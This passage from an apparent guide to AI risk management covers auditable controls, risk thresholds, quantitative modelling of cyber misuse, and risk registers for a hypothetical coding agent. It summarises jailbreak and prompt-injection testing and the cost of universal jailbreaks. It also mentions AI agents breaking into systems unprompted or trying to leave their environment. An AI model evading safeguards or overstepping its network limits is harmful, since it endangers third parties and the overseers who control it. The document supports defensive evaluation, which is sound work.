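A control is auditable if someone outside the team can check it and could find that it has failed. It needs a stated objective, a named owner, evidence kept by that owner, and a test that defines what counts as failure. Suppose the coding agent's documentation says: "We restrict the agent's network access appropriately and monitor for misuse." No test result could contradict this, because nobody has said what "appropriately" means. The first half could become the following control.

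| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Objective | During a customer's session, the agent cannot connect to any network address that the customer's administrators have not approved. |
| Owner | The head of the team that runs the agent's network software. A named deputy covers absences. |
| Evidence | The approved list and every change to it, a log of all attempted connections that the agent cannot edit, and the dated result of each test. |
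| Test | Before each release, and once a week afterwards, someone outside the owner's team attempts 300 connections from inside the agent's environment to unapproved test addresses that the company owns. |
| Failure | Any attempt succeeds, or the log omits one. The owner then turns off network access for new sessions until a repeat test passes. |

The monitoring half needs a separate control because it would have a different owner and test. If one control covered both halves, a good result for one could hide that the other was missing.

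This version is much better than the original, but passing the test is only limited evidence that it works. If the 300 attempts were a random sample of everything the agent might try, a perfect score would give 95% confidence that the true failure rate was below about 1%. Showing that it was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts. But a scripted test is not a random sample, and an agent looking for a way to finish its task may try things the script's author never considered. The team should therefore also test the agent itself, in a sealed copy of the product, on tasks it cannot complete without an unapproved address. The control also does not protect systems on the approved list, such as the customer's own servers. Protecting those would require limits on the agent's passwords and permissions.

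Attacking a control shows whether someone can beat it, while a drill shows whether staff respond in time when it fails. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI gave drills a lower priority in favor of continuous testing by people who act as attackers. That makes sense for filters and refusals, but less so for an emergency shutdown, which may depend on whether the person with authority answers the phone at night.

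### The Cloud Security Alliance's controls

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security standards, is trying to write auditable AI controls for the whole industry. It first released its AI Controls Matrix in 2025. The current version, described in Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026), has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, up from 243. It comes with guidance for implementers and auditors and a 320-item questionnaire. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) treats this supporting material as at least as important as the added controls, because it is meant to help organizations move from planning to implementation.

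The matrix assigns controls to five roles: model provider, application provider, orchestrated service provider (a company that coordinates models and other services), cloud provider and AI customer. These roles would be useful for the coding agent because its seller is both the model provider and the application provider, but the customer decides which addresses to approve. An auditor who looked only at the seller might confirm that the software enforces the list of approved addresses but miss that the customer had approved far too many.

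Most of the matrix is ordinary security work. Seventeen of its 18 domains correspond to those in the alliance's existing matrix for cloud computing, though some now include AI-specific controls. The eighteenth, Model Security, has 13 controls, such as those for protecting a model's weights and preventing manipulation of the model. Ordinary security is important for catastrophic risk because a thief who copies the weights also escapes the developer's monitoring. But a company could meet the great majority of the objectives without asking whether its product could help someone build a weapon.

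The alliance also compares the matrix with other standards and laws. Bregkou reports that 50 of the 247 objectives have full counterparts in the EU's AI Act, 112 have partial ones and 85 have none. These figures don't show how much of the Act the matrix covers, which a company needs to know if it wants to comply with the Act. Product owners should also ask what kind of assessment a supplier has had. At Level 1 of the alliance's assurance program, the supplier assesses itself, and only Level 2 requires an outside audit.

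The Cloud Security Alliance announced an extension for extreme risks in April 2026. *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) argues that many existing controls are too abstract to validate, too static to capture how a running system behaves, or too narrow to deal with failures that spread. The annex will identify the most relevant controls in the matrix, add new ones to fill critical gaps, and specify evidence and tests for each. Planned tests include checking that nobody can bypass human approval and that shutdown and rollback work under pressure. Evidence would include logs from running systems, results from simulated attacks and records of incident drills. The coding agent's network control has to meet a similar standard of auditability.

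Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder of long-term AI safety work, is supporting the project, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026). The announcement does not give the amount. The April plan had four phases:

- From June to September 2026, turn catastrophic scenarios into control language.
- From October to December 2026, develop ways to test the controls consistently.
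- From January to June 2027, run pilot assessments with AI labs, other businesses and cloud providers, and train assessors.
- From July to December 2027, open public registry entries and publish a report on the state of catastrophic-risk controls.

The schedule may have loosened since. The project page, Cloud Security Alliance's *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, shows drafting of the controls continuing into 2027, with pilot audits that year and completion still due in December. In a press release of 5 August, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) described three successive phases: developing the controls, expert review and pilot audits.

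The alliance does not appear to have published official control text for the annex by early December 2026. A draft on its labs site dates from March, before the project started in June and before the expert group writing the controls was convened, so it would be unwise to treat that draft as the annex. A team that ships the coding agent in early 2027 will have to write its own controls for catastrophic risk. It can use the kinds of evidence the alliance has named, but it cannot yet claim to meet the annex.

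The pilots will be the main test of the project. Organizations can volunteer for an audit, and those that do may well have better controls than those that don't. A pilot in which every participant passed would therefore be weak evidence that the controls can detect a dangerous product. A pilot that included systems with known faults would be more informative, because it would show whether the auditors could find those faults.

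### Evidence on which controls work

A team with limited time needs to know which controls reduce risk the most, but there is little evidence on this. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), the largest collection of proposals, lists 831 measures from 13 frameworks. Only 101 of these (12%) were technical or security measures, while 295 concerned operations such as testing and monitoring, 248 governance, and 171 transparency. Testing and auditing had 127 entries, compared with nine for aligning models and eight for releasing products in stages.

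These numbers reflect what framework writers tend to recommend. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, they do not indicate how important a measure is or how many companies have adopted it, and the review did not evaluate effectiveness, cost or how measures affect one another. Many of the measures did not specify which risk they were for, so a product team would have to work out a pathway to harm before using them.

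How much protection a second control adds depends on whether it misses the same attempts as the first. Suppose a filter and a monitor each miss 10% of attempted misuse. If their failures are unrelated, only 1% of attempts will get past both, but if they miss the same attempts, 10% will. A company can find out which case is closer to the truth only by testing the controls together.

Expert surveys come closer to ranking the measures. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures and four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and discrimination. Depending on the risk, 70–91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would reduce it effectively. Agreement was 70–86% for risk assessments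 before deployment, 62–87% for outside audits before deployment, and 51–84% for filtering inputs and outputs.

Filtering was the only one of the survey's eight priorities that operates inside a product. Identity checks, staged release and limits on a model's tools were on the list of 27 measures but did not make the eight. They may still be good controls for catastrophic risk, because Uuk and colleagues chose priorities that did well across all four kinds of risk. An identity check could be valuable against someone trying to build a bomb but do nothing about discrimination. The experts also assumed that the law required the measures, companies carried them out well and competent regulators supervised them. Only about six of the 76 experts worked in industry, where people would have the most experience of how such measures fail in practice.

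Another survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports the judgments of 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. It defines catastrophe by thresholds such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If current trends continued, the experts put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24. They thought pragmatic mitigations would make harms less severe, but still put the probability above 10% for five kinds of risk, including dangerous capabilities and the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. Because these are opinions about a whole package of measures, a product owner cannot use them to decide which measure to build first.

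Incident records show what organizations do after something goes wrong. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and found explicit responses in 6,893 of them. About 40% of the labels they assigned to these responses did not fit the categories from the review of 831 measures, so they added categories for restricting or correcting a system, legal enforcement, financial measures, and avoidance and denial. The last category shows that a response to an incident may not be a control. The study shows which responses journalists reported but, despite its title, does not compare their results. Most of the incidents were probably far less severe than a catastrophe.

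None of these studies compared products that had a control with otherwise similar products that did not. Such a trial would be hard to run for catastrophes because they are rare, but companies can compare controls on a smaller outcome, such as the share of planted misuse that gets through. Anthropic did something similar when it checked Claude Fable 5's protections against its own incidents. That is more direct evidence than any survey provides, although it comes from one company assessing its own controls after the event. For now, a good test of a control in a team's own product is a better guide than the control's place in a general ranking.

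### Whether checklists reward paperwork

An engineer might object that all this will produce documents instead of safety. Writing a policy is easier than building a reliable monitor, and a company may get credit for both on a 320-question questionnaire. People accountable for the number of completed controls will tend to choose easy ones. The work also takes up time that engineers could spend fixing known weaknesses.

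This objection has a lot of merit. Campos and colleagues warn that risk management processes can become "purely performative" without regular checks by independent groups, and OpenAI says its own examples of safeguards are not a definitive checklist. The engineer is right to scorn a control that passes whenever a document exists. For example, the control "the team has a network policy" would pass even while the coding agent was attacking a hospital.

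The incidents at Anthropic are a good argument for some checklists. The models reached real victims because a test environment was misconfigured, and checking before every run that the environment had no internet connection would have prevented it. Experts forget simple steps when they are busy, and understanding a model's values, however well, would not have closed that connection. This checklist item works because the checker has to look at the network and may find it open.

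A test that can fail partly addresses the objection that controls are just paperwork, though teams can learn to satisfy tests too. If the coding agent's weekly test always used the same 300 addresses, its engineers could end up blocking those addresses and little else. Testers should change the cases and keep some of them secret from the people who maintain the control. A team could also drop controls that have never affected a decision and that nobody can connect to a pathway to harm, which would leave more time for the other controls.

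A checklist can cover only the pathways to harm that someone has thought of, and OpenAI's standard requires safeguards only for those that are plausible and known. To find others, Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended testing, in which people inside and outside the company look for dangers without keeping to predefined categories. Their example is models that can take in very long documents. A developer might have removed dangerous biological knowledge from such a model's training data and considered the risk dealt with, but the model could still become helpful to an attacker through material it reads during use. The developer would then have to revise the threat model and recheck every control that relied on the model lacking that knowledge.

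## Setting limits that can be measured

The coding agent's network control has to block every unapproved connection, but few other controls can meet that standard. A product team needs to know how often the others can fail, which depends on how much harm the product could do without them and how much risk the company will accept.

### Tolerance, risk indicators and control indicators

Campos and colleagues tie these quantities together. A company first states its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. It then chooses a risk indicator, a measurement that stands in for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. It also chooses a control indicator, which measures how well the protections work, such as the share of attempted misuse that gets past them. Each indicator has a threshold, and the thresholds are paired, so if a model scores above a certain level,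 its protections must meet a certain standard.

Fixing any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determines the third. A company that knows its tolerance and its model's abilities can work out how good its controls must be. If it knows its tolerance and how good its controls are, it can work out how capable a model it can offer. Campos and colleagues observe that developers often have to start from their controls, because few controls exist for the most serious risks. They think a company that cannot meet the required control threshold should pause development until it can.

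Campos and colleagues give an example, which they label fictional, using Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, the developer must maintain "security level 3", a step on a scale of how hard the model is to steal, to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. They add that such links between capability and risk are still hard to establish. The example would also be incomplete for a product team, since protecting a model from theft does not stop a paying customer from misusing it. For misuse, they suggest measures such as the number of jailbroken interactions per month, meaning interactions in which a user's prompts get around the model's safeguards.

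Campos and colleagues would prefer companies to state a tolerance as a probability and an amount of damage per year. Where damage is hard to quantify, a company could describe a scenario instead, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Ideally a regulator would choose the number, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. No AI developer had explicitly set such a tolerance when Campos and colleagues wrote in 2025, and SaferAI scored all twelve companies it assessed below 25% for defining one. A company without a stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk through its choice of controls, but outsiders can't tell what that level is.

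Published frameworks contain a few numbers, which *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) collects. The coding company Magic set its cyber threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks. Meta's threshold refers to vulnerabilities that would take expert teams a month or more to find. OpenAI proposed a doubling of an attacker's productivity in its first framework, in 2023, but later dropped it. xAI defines catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These numbers describe a dangerous ability or a catastrophic outcome, not the probability of catastrophe that the company would accept. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) likewise found that company frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

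Campos and colleagues compare a risk tolerance to a budget that a developer can spend on different capabilities. A company that wants a very good coding model might allot more of its budget to the risk of cyber misuse and leave less for other risks. It would also have to divide the budget among its products. If ten product teams each accepted an independent 1% chance of catastrophe per year, the company's total annual risk would be almost 10%.

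### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that 20 groups a year would seriously attempt to use the coding agent for a catastrophic cyberattack, and that unrestricted help from the agent would raise each group's chance of success by 2 percentage points. Without controls, the agent would add 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 catastrophes a year. The company will tolerate at most 0.01 added catastrophes a year, or one per century. Since 0.01 is 2.5% of 0.4, at most 2.5% of the attempts may get past the controls.

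The general formula is:

added catastrophes per year = attempts × uplift × share of attempts that get past the controls

"Uplift" here means the increase in an attacker's chance of success. The company would have to estimate it from a risk indicator such as a test score. The control indicator is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards.

| Situation | Added catastrophes a year without controls | Share of attempts that may get past |
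|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.4 | 2.5% |
| Uplift doubles to 4 points | 0.8 | 1.25% |
| Two such products share the tolerance equally | 0.4 each | 1.25% each |
| Two products, and uplift doubles in both | 0.8 each | 0.625% each |

Controls that work as well as before can therefore become inadequate when the model improves. If the team switched the agent to a model with twice the uplift and kept controls that let 2.5% of attempts through, the risk would be twice the team's tolerance.

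The equal split assumes that each product attracts 20 attempts of its own. If the second product drew half of the first one's attackers and no new ones, each would face ten attempts and could still let 2.5% through. A product owner who wants a larger share of the company's budget therefore has to show who the extra users would be, which depends partly on marketing and terms of access.

The company can also use the formula in reverse. If the best available controls let 10% of attempts through, the company can stay within its tolerance only if the uplift is at most half a percentage point or it restricts access enough to cut the number of serious attempts from 20 to five. It could also decide not to sell the product.

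Besides being deliberately misused, the agent could break into someone's systems without being asked, as models under test did in 2026. For that risk, the company has to count sessions instead of attackers. At a million sessions a month, a tolerance of 0.01 catastrophes a year would allow one catastrophe per 1.2 billion sessions. No company could run enough tests to demonstrate that rate directly, so it would have to estimate each step of the pathway separately, beginning with how often the agent tries to leave its environment and how often the network control fails to stop it. Aviation engineers have the same difficulty with their limit of one failure per billion flight hours, which is one reason they use fault trees.

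Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a way to estimate how often a model will misbehave over more requests than anyone has tested. They measured the probability that each request would produce a given bad behavior, and found that the highest probability they observed grew predictably as they tried more requests. Their forecasts held for increases of up to a thousandfold, so a developer might test a million requests and forecast what would happen over a billion. The method addresses the right problem, but an agent's session lasts for hours and is much harder to sample than a single request.

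### What tests can prove

To support the 2.5% limit at 95% confidence, the company needs 119 independent tests in which the controls never fail. If the true failure rate were 2.5%, the chance of no failures in 119 tests would be 0.975^119, or just under 5%. If the controls fail once, the company needs 188 tests in all. A limit of 1.25% requires 239 tests without a failure.

Each of these tests has to represent a whole attempt by a serious group. If one took a skilled tester two weeks, 119 would take one person more than four years. The tests would not be independent if the company ran 119 variations on one trick in an afternoon, because controls that stop the first would probably stop the rest.

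The company also has to state whether its failure rate is per try or per attacker. If each try has a 2.5% chance of getting past the controls and an attacker makes ten independent tries, the attacker succeeds about 22% of the time. The agent would then add about 0.09 catastrophes a year, nine times the tolerance. To keep the attacker's overall chance of success at 2.5%, the rate per try would have to be about 0.25%, which would take nearly 1,200 clean tests to support. Real tries are seldom independent. An attacker may learn from each failure, making later tries more likely to succeed, but a company that bans accounts may prevent most of those tries.

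Published results can mislead readers in the same way. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by the security company Gray Swan in which attackers hid instructions in material that a model would read. The attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for the worst model. If the attacks were independent, 2.5% within 15 attacks would mean about 0.17% per attack. A product owner who mistook the 2.5% for a rate per attack would expect attackers to succeed about 32% of the time within 15 attacks, and might reject one of the best models tested.

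The scoring method can matter as much as the number of tries. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating the same requests had an apparent success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and 42% in an informal review by people. A control threshold of "no more than 2.5%" therefore has little meaning until the company specifies the number of tries and how it judges success.

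Developers can avoid the problem of counting tries by measuring effort. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that pays skilled testers to extract a set of harmful answers from a protected model and records how long it takes them. When testers trip an alarm, the developer doesn't ban them but adds to their recorded time the time a real attacker would need to get a new account. Experts then estimate how long attackers would persist and how likely they are to succeed after a given amount of work. Yearly risk is the number of attempts, times the damage from each success, times the chance of success averaged over how long attackers persist. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the product gives the risk the product adds.

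Suppose, using invented numbers, that novices with unrestricted AI help need ten weeks of work to have a real chance of success, and that evading the safeguards adds another 30. If one in five would keep going for ten weeks but only one in 50 for 40 weeks, the safeguards reduce the number who reach a real chance of success by 90%, even though anyone willing to work for 40 weeks can evade them.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated what would happen if someone published a universal jailbreak, which would restore unrestricted help for nearly any request. In their example, risk took three months to exceed the threshold, so a developer that could fix or restrict the product within one month would act in time. This result assumes a harm that would take a novice months to cause. They leave open the question of faster harms, which would include many cyberattacks, so the coding agent's owner could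 not assume that responding within a month would be soon enough.

Effort can also be measured in money. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from a nonprofit that tests AI security, puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at roughly $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found none in 1,500 attacks each on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so it put the cost for those models above $14,200.

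This is impressive, and a difference that large would remain even if the method had considerable error. But an attacker may try as often as the testers did. Of the 1,500 attacks, 1,000 were random combinations of known techniques, and none of these succeeded. That result is compatible with a success rate of 0.3% per attack. At that rate, someone who also made 1,000 random attacks would succeed at least once about 95% of the time, unless the company banned them first. The testers also used only techniques that were already public, and FAR.AI describes its accompanying standard as a minimum.

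### The draft Jailbreak Rating Framework

Companies cannot easily compare these results because each has its own way of judging how bad a jailbreak is. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft of a shared scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. The framework is loosely modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. Kumari's *Explained* describes the Forum's aim as a common method for measuring attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards, so that developers know which weaknesses need attention. Anthropic had earlier circulated its own draft scale, which it worked on with outside partners.

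The framework described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria. Capability gain and scope are used to judge its severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery are used to judge its likelihood.

| Score | What it measures | Lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do | 0: nothing beyond existing models and tools; 3: about as much as a model with no safeguards |
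| Capability scope | How widely the jailbreak works | 0: one action or target; 3: at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | How easily an attacker can put the jailbreak to use | Higher scores mean less difficulty |
| Ease of discovery | How easily someone can find the jailbreak | Higher scores mean less difficulty |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can raise or lower the result. For instance, a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic may score 0 for gain, because attackers can already buy that service. The Forum stresses that such a jailbreak can still cause harm and that ordinary security practices and usage policies should deal with it.

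The baseline for capability gain moves as other models and tools improve. A jailbreak that gets the coding agent to find flaws in old software might score 2 for gain in 2026. By 2028 a free model might do the job equally well, and the jailbreak would then score 0, even though nobody had improved the agent's controls. The lower score is useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, since fixing this one would no longer deny attackers much. But the score is a poor measure of whether a company's controls are improving, because it can fall when a competitor releases something with weak protections. A team that tracks scores over several years would have to record what it compared each jailbreak with.

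The scale also doesn't supply the number that the worked example needs, which is the share of attempts that get past all of a product's controls. It rates individual jailbreaks, and a 3 is not three times as bad as a 1. A product team could still count the unresolved jailbreaks at each rating and record how many days fixes take. These figures would be a usable control indicator if the team kept searching equally hard, since a team that searches less will find fewer jailbreaks.

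Version 1.0 covers only cybersecurity. It is open for comment until December 21, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

### Quantitative models of cyber misuse

The weakest numbers in the worked example are the 20 attempts and the 2-point uplift. Researchers have begun to estimate such quantities, mainly for cyberattacks, where there is some history to draw on. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) was an early attempt to link Cybench scores to probabilities by asking experts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues then set out a six-step method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). It ends in a statement of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages", which could also be used to express a tolerance.

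Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) give the fullest application so far in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage per success. To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of hackers' methods, and multiplied the probabilities of success at each step.

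The researchers first estimated these values for a world without useful AI, using crime data and case studies that cybersecurity experts then reviewed. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how each value would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular exercise from Cybench or from BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. Each expert gave 50 estimates, with ranges, in each of two rounds. For the other eight risk models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible ones. Finally, they drew random values from the ranges many times to get a distribution of yearly losses.

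The best AI of October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine models. No single factor explained the increases, as AI sometimes brought in more attackers and sometimes made each attack more likely to work. Expected losses fell in the other two models, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline data had, which lowered the averages, so the method may explain part of the fall. When the researchers assumed an AI that could solve every exercise, estimated losses rose well above the level for 2025.

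The differences between human and simulated experts' estimates matter to anyone hoping to set limits cheaply. On the ransomware model that both groups worked on, their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times as large. In the worked example, a tenfold rise in uplift would cut the permitted share of successful attempts from 2.5% to 0.25%.

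Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI. They note that their risk model could also multiply by the probability that an attacker gets such access, but they left this factor out because determined attackers could still jailbreak the leading AI models. This probability is the control indicator in the worked example. A product team could add its own figure for it, but the results would still leave out any new defenses that potential victims adopt. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and suggest using the risk models to compare risks and set priorities.

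In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply expected harm by a factor for how the company releases the model, which is especially relevant to products. The factor is 1 for access through a public API, less than 1 for restricted access, and can be more than 1 for openly released weights. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for this factor is the weakest in their risk model, and they describe all their parameter values as illustrative.

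Even the current cost of cybercrime is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. If AI increased cybercrime by 1%, the added damage would be $5 billion a year based on the worldwide estimate, but $166 million based on the FBI figure. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any numerical limit, and used their method to list what evidence was missing.

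### The dispute over quantification

Critics object first that the inputs are guesses. If the number of attempts and the uplift in the worked example could each be four times too high or too low, the share of attempts allowed past the controls could lie anywhere between 0.16% and 40%. A calculation with a range that wide seems to offer little beyond the appearance of rigor. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that added detail can make this worse by giving a false sense of accuracy. Several of them built the models described above, so these critics want the approach to succeed.

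The usual reply is that a company that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to release the coding agent. If it does release it, it has in effect judged the risk low enough, and nobody can check the reasoning. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers lets experts find where they disagree. Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally more helpful than no model. This seems right as long as the company reports the range as well as the central figure. The range can settle some decisions. If testers got past the agent's controls in half of their serious attempts, the product would fail under every combination of inputs in the example.

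A harder problem is that criminal groups, unlike engine parts, adapt and look for the weakest point in the inspection schedule. A failure rate measured in October may be wrong by December because someone has posted a new jailbreak. The coding agent's defenders will also change what they do. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models describe a single point in time and do not capture these changes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* includes defenses in its Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities), but a standard Bayesian network cannot directly represent attackers and defenders reacting to one another.

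The best response is to keep measuring. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer continues to pay testers after release and lets them look for jailbreaks wherever an attacker would, including on black markets. The workshop participants generally favored updating risk models when the evidence changes, for example after a novel attack or the release of a much stronger model, and not only on a fixed schedule. These practices don't make the October figure correct in December, but they reduce how long a company relies on it.

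Another difficulty is that nobody can check the final estimate for a rare event. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but no such record exists for AI-enabled catastrophes, which the risk models are meant to help prevent. Researchers can still check parts of a risk model. For example, they can run a controlled trial in which they give only some novices an AI model, and see whether the difference in success at a hacking task matches the uplift experts predicted. Jackson and colleagues recommend this kind of partial validation. It could show that an estimate of uplift is badly wrong, but it could provide little evidence about how many groups would attempt an attack.

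The link between test results and harm is also weak. A model that solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises does not have a 60% chance of breaking into a bank. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of the field, found that test designers often wrongly treat frequencies from their tests as probabilities. Murray and colleagues concede that no objective data connects benchmark scores with attackers' success, so they had to ask experts. They also had no suitable benchmark for social engineering (tricking people), although some of the attacks they considered depend on it. Better tests would help, especially ones built around a specific pathway to harm.

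Jackson and colleagues point out that models cover only the attacks someone thought to include, so their totals may be closer to a lower bound on the risk than to a best estimate. This limitation matters most for release decisions. A lower bound can be enough to rank two controls or to show that a product exceeds its tolerance, but it cannot show that the product is within its tolerance, which is what a company wants to claim at launch. The 119 clean tests have the same limitation.

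One recommendation from the workshop is to record, for every number in a risk model, the evidence behind it, how confident the team is in it, and what new information would change it. This would take a product team very little work. The coding agent's team would have to write down where "20 serious attempts a year" came from and which colleagues would notice if the number reached 40.

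## What a risk register records

The coding agent's team needs one place to keep its estimates, the evidence behind them and the names of the people who would notice a change. Risk managers call this a risk register, a maintained record of each risk and its owner, level, controls and next steps. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to keep one continuously up to date, as a tool for all employees. That openness has a drawback for catastrophic risks, because a good entry describes how a disaster could happen and where the defenses against it are weak. A company could let every employee see the status of each risk but restrict the details.

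Several other documents overlap with a risk register. A catalogue such as the public AI Risk Repository covers what might go wrong with AI in general. It may prompt a team to add an entry to its register, but it lists no owners or deadlines. A developer publishes a system card, usually at a model's release, to tell outsiders about the model's risks and what the developer did to reduce them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument can draw on facts in the register, but the register alone does not show that a product is safe.

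Safety engineers use a close equivalent of the risk register called a hazard log, which tracks the hazards an organization has to mitigate and may be linked to a system for assigning the work. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) suggest in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that frontier AI developers are in some ways well placed to keep such logs, since they already publish test results and system cards. This seems a little optimistic, because those publications could supply much of the content, but a log also needs someone to check later whether the work was done.

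### The fields SaferAI proposes

Campos and colleagues suggest six fields for each risk. The first is the risk owner, the person responsible for managing it. Without a named owner, the product, security and policy teams may each assume that another team is dealing with the risk.

The second field gives the level of risk before and after controls. The gap between the two shows how much the product depends on its controls. Suppose two products each have a residual risk, after controls, of 0.01 catastrophes a year. Without controls, the first would have a risk of 0.4 and the second 0.012. A register with only the residual figures would make them look equally safe, though a failure of controls would raise the risk far more in the first.

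Risk indicators show whether the danger is changing between reviews. Campos and colleagues include signals from outside the company, such as cybercriminals' growing use of language models. Without indicators, the recorded risk level is only someone's opinion on the day they wrote it. Control indicators do the same for the protections. If a register has none, a risk marked "mitigated" may mean only that an engineer once built a protection against it.

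The fifth field, the mapping, records the paired thresholds for these indicators and the residual risk expected if the controls meet their thresholds. Without this mapping, a team would have to decide what a worrying test score means after seeing it, perhaps a week before launch, when everyone has a reason to judge the existing controls good enough.

The last field is an action plan with deadlines, responsibilities and resources. Without one, a register can become a list of known problems that nobody is fixing.

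### An entry for the coding agent

SaferAI's fields suit a register that covers all of a developer's models. A register for one product also needs the fields in the last five rows of this entry. Everything in the entry is invented, and the estimates come from the earlier worked example.

| Field | Entry on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risk | A customer uses the coding agent for a cyberattack that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage |
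| Risk owner | Head of cyber misuse prevention, with a named deputy |
| Risk before and after controls | Before: 0.4 added catastrophes a year. After: up to 0.02, on the tests so far. Tolerance: 0.01 |
| Risk indicators | The agent solves 22 of 40 attack exercises (55%) with its own tools. After launch: serious attempts detected per quarter |
| Controls and control indicator | Identity checks, refusals, session monitor, account bans. None of 60 serious test attempts got past them all |
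| Mapping | Under 40% of exercises solved: up to 10% of attempts may get past. From 40% to 60%: 2.5%. Over 60%: 1.25%. Each pair keeps the risk at or below 0.01 a year |
| Action plan | Head of testing: run 59 more serious attempts with 12 testers by 26 February 2027. If one succeeds, fix the weakness and restart the count |
| Version covered | Agent 1.0 on the current model, for business customers only, with no free trial |
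| Controls shared with other products | The session monitor also serves the chat assistant and the API. Its owner must warn this risk's owner before changing it |
| Assumptions | About 20 groups a year make a serious attempt (low confidence). The company hosts the model, so it can close an account at once |
| Reopen the entry if | The agent gets a new model or tool, customers can join without an identity check, the agent solves over 60% of the exercises, or monitoring finds ten serious attempts in a quarter |
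| Residual risk accepted by | Nobody yet. Decision due 5 March 2027 |

A result of "none of 60" shows, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is no higher than about 4.9%. Since 4.9% of 0.4 is about 0.02, the team has not yet shown that the product is within its tolerance of 0.01. That would take 119 clean tests in total, so the team has 59 still to run.

This entry omits the network control because it would do little against this risk. A malicious customer chooses which addresses to approve and can approve the victim's. The control belongs in a second entry, on the agent breaking into other systems without being asked. If the register combined the two risks under "cyber", the network control would seem to protect against both, though it is strong only against the second.

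The version field stops an old approval from covering a new product. If the team later lets the agent open any web page, the entry will show that it was written for an agent without that ability. The reopening conditions can come directly from the company's Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice. The final field matches a practice that Feakins and colleagues describe in safety-critical industries, where developers document everything they did about a residual risk and a responsible person then accepts the risk or commits more resources. A blank in this field shows that the decision is still open.

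### The UK government's toolkit

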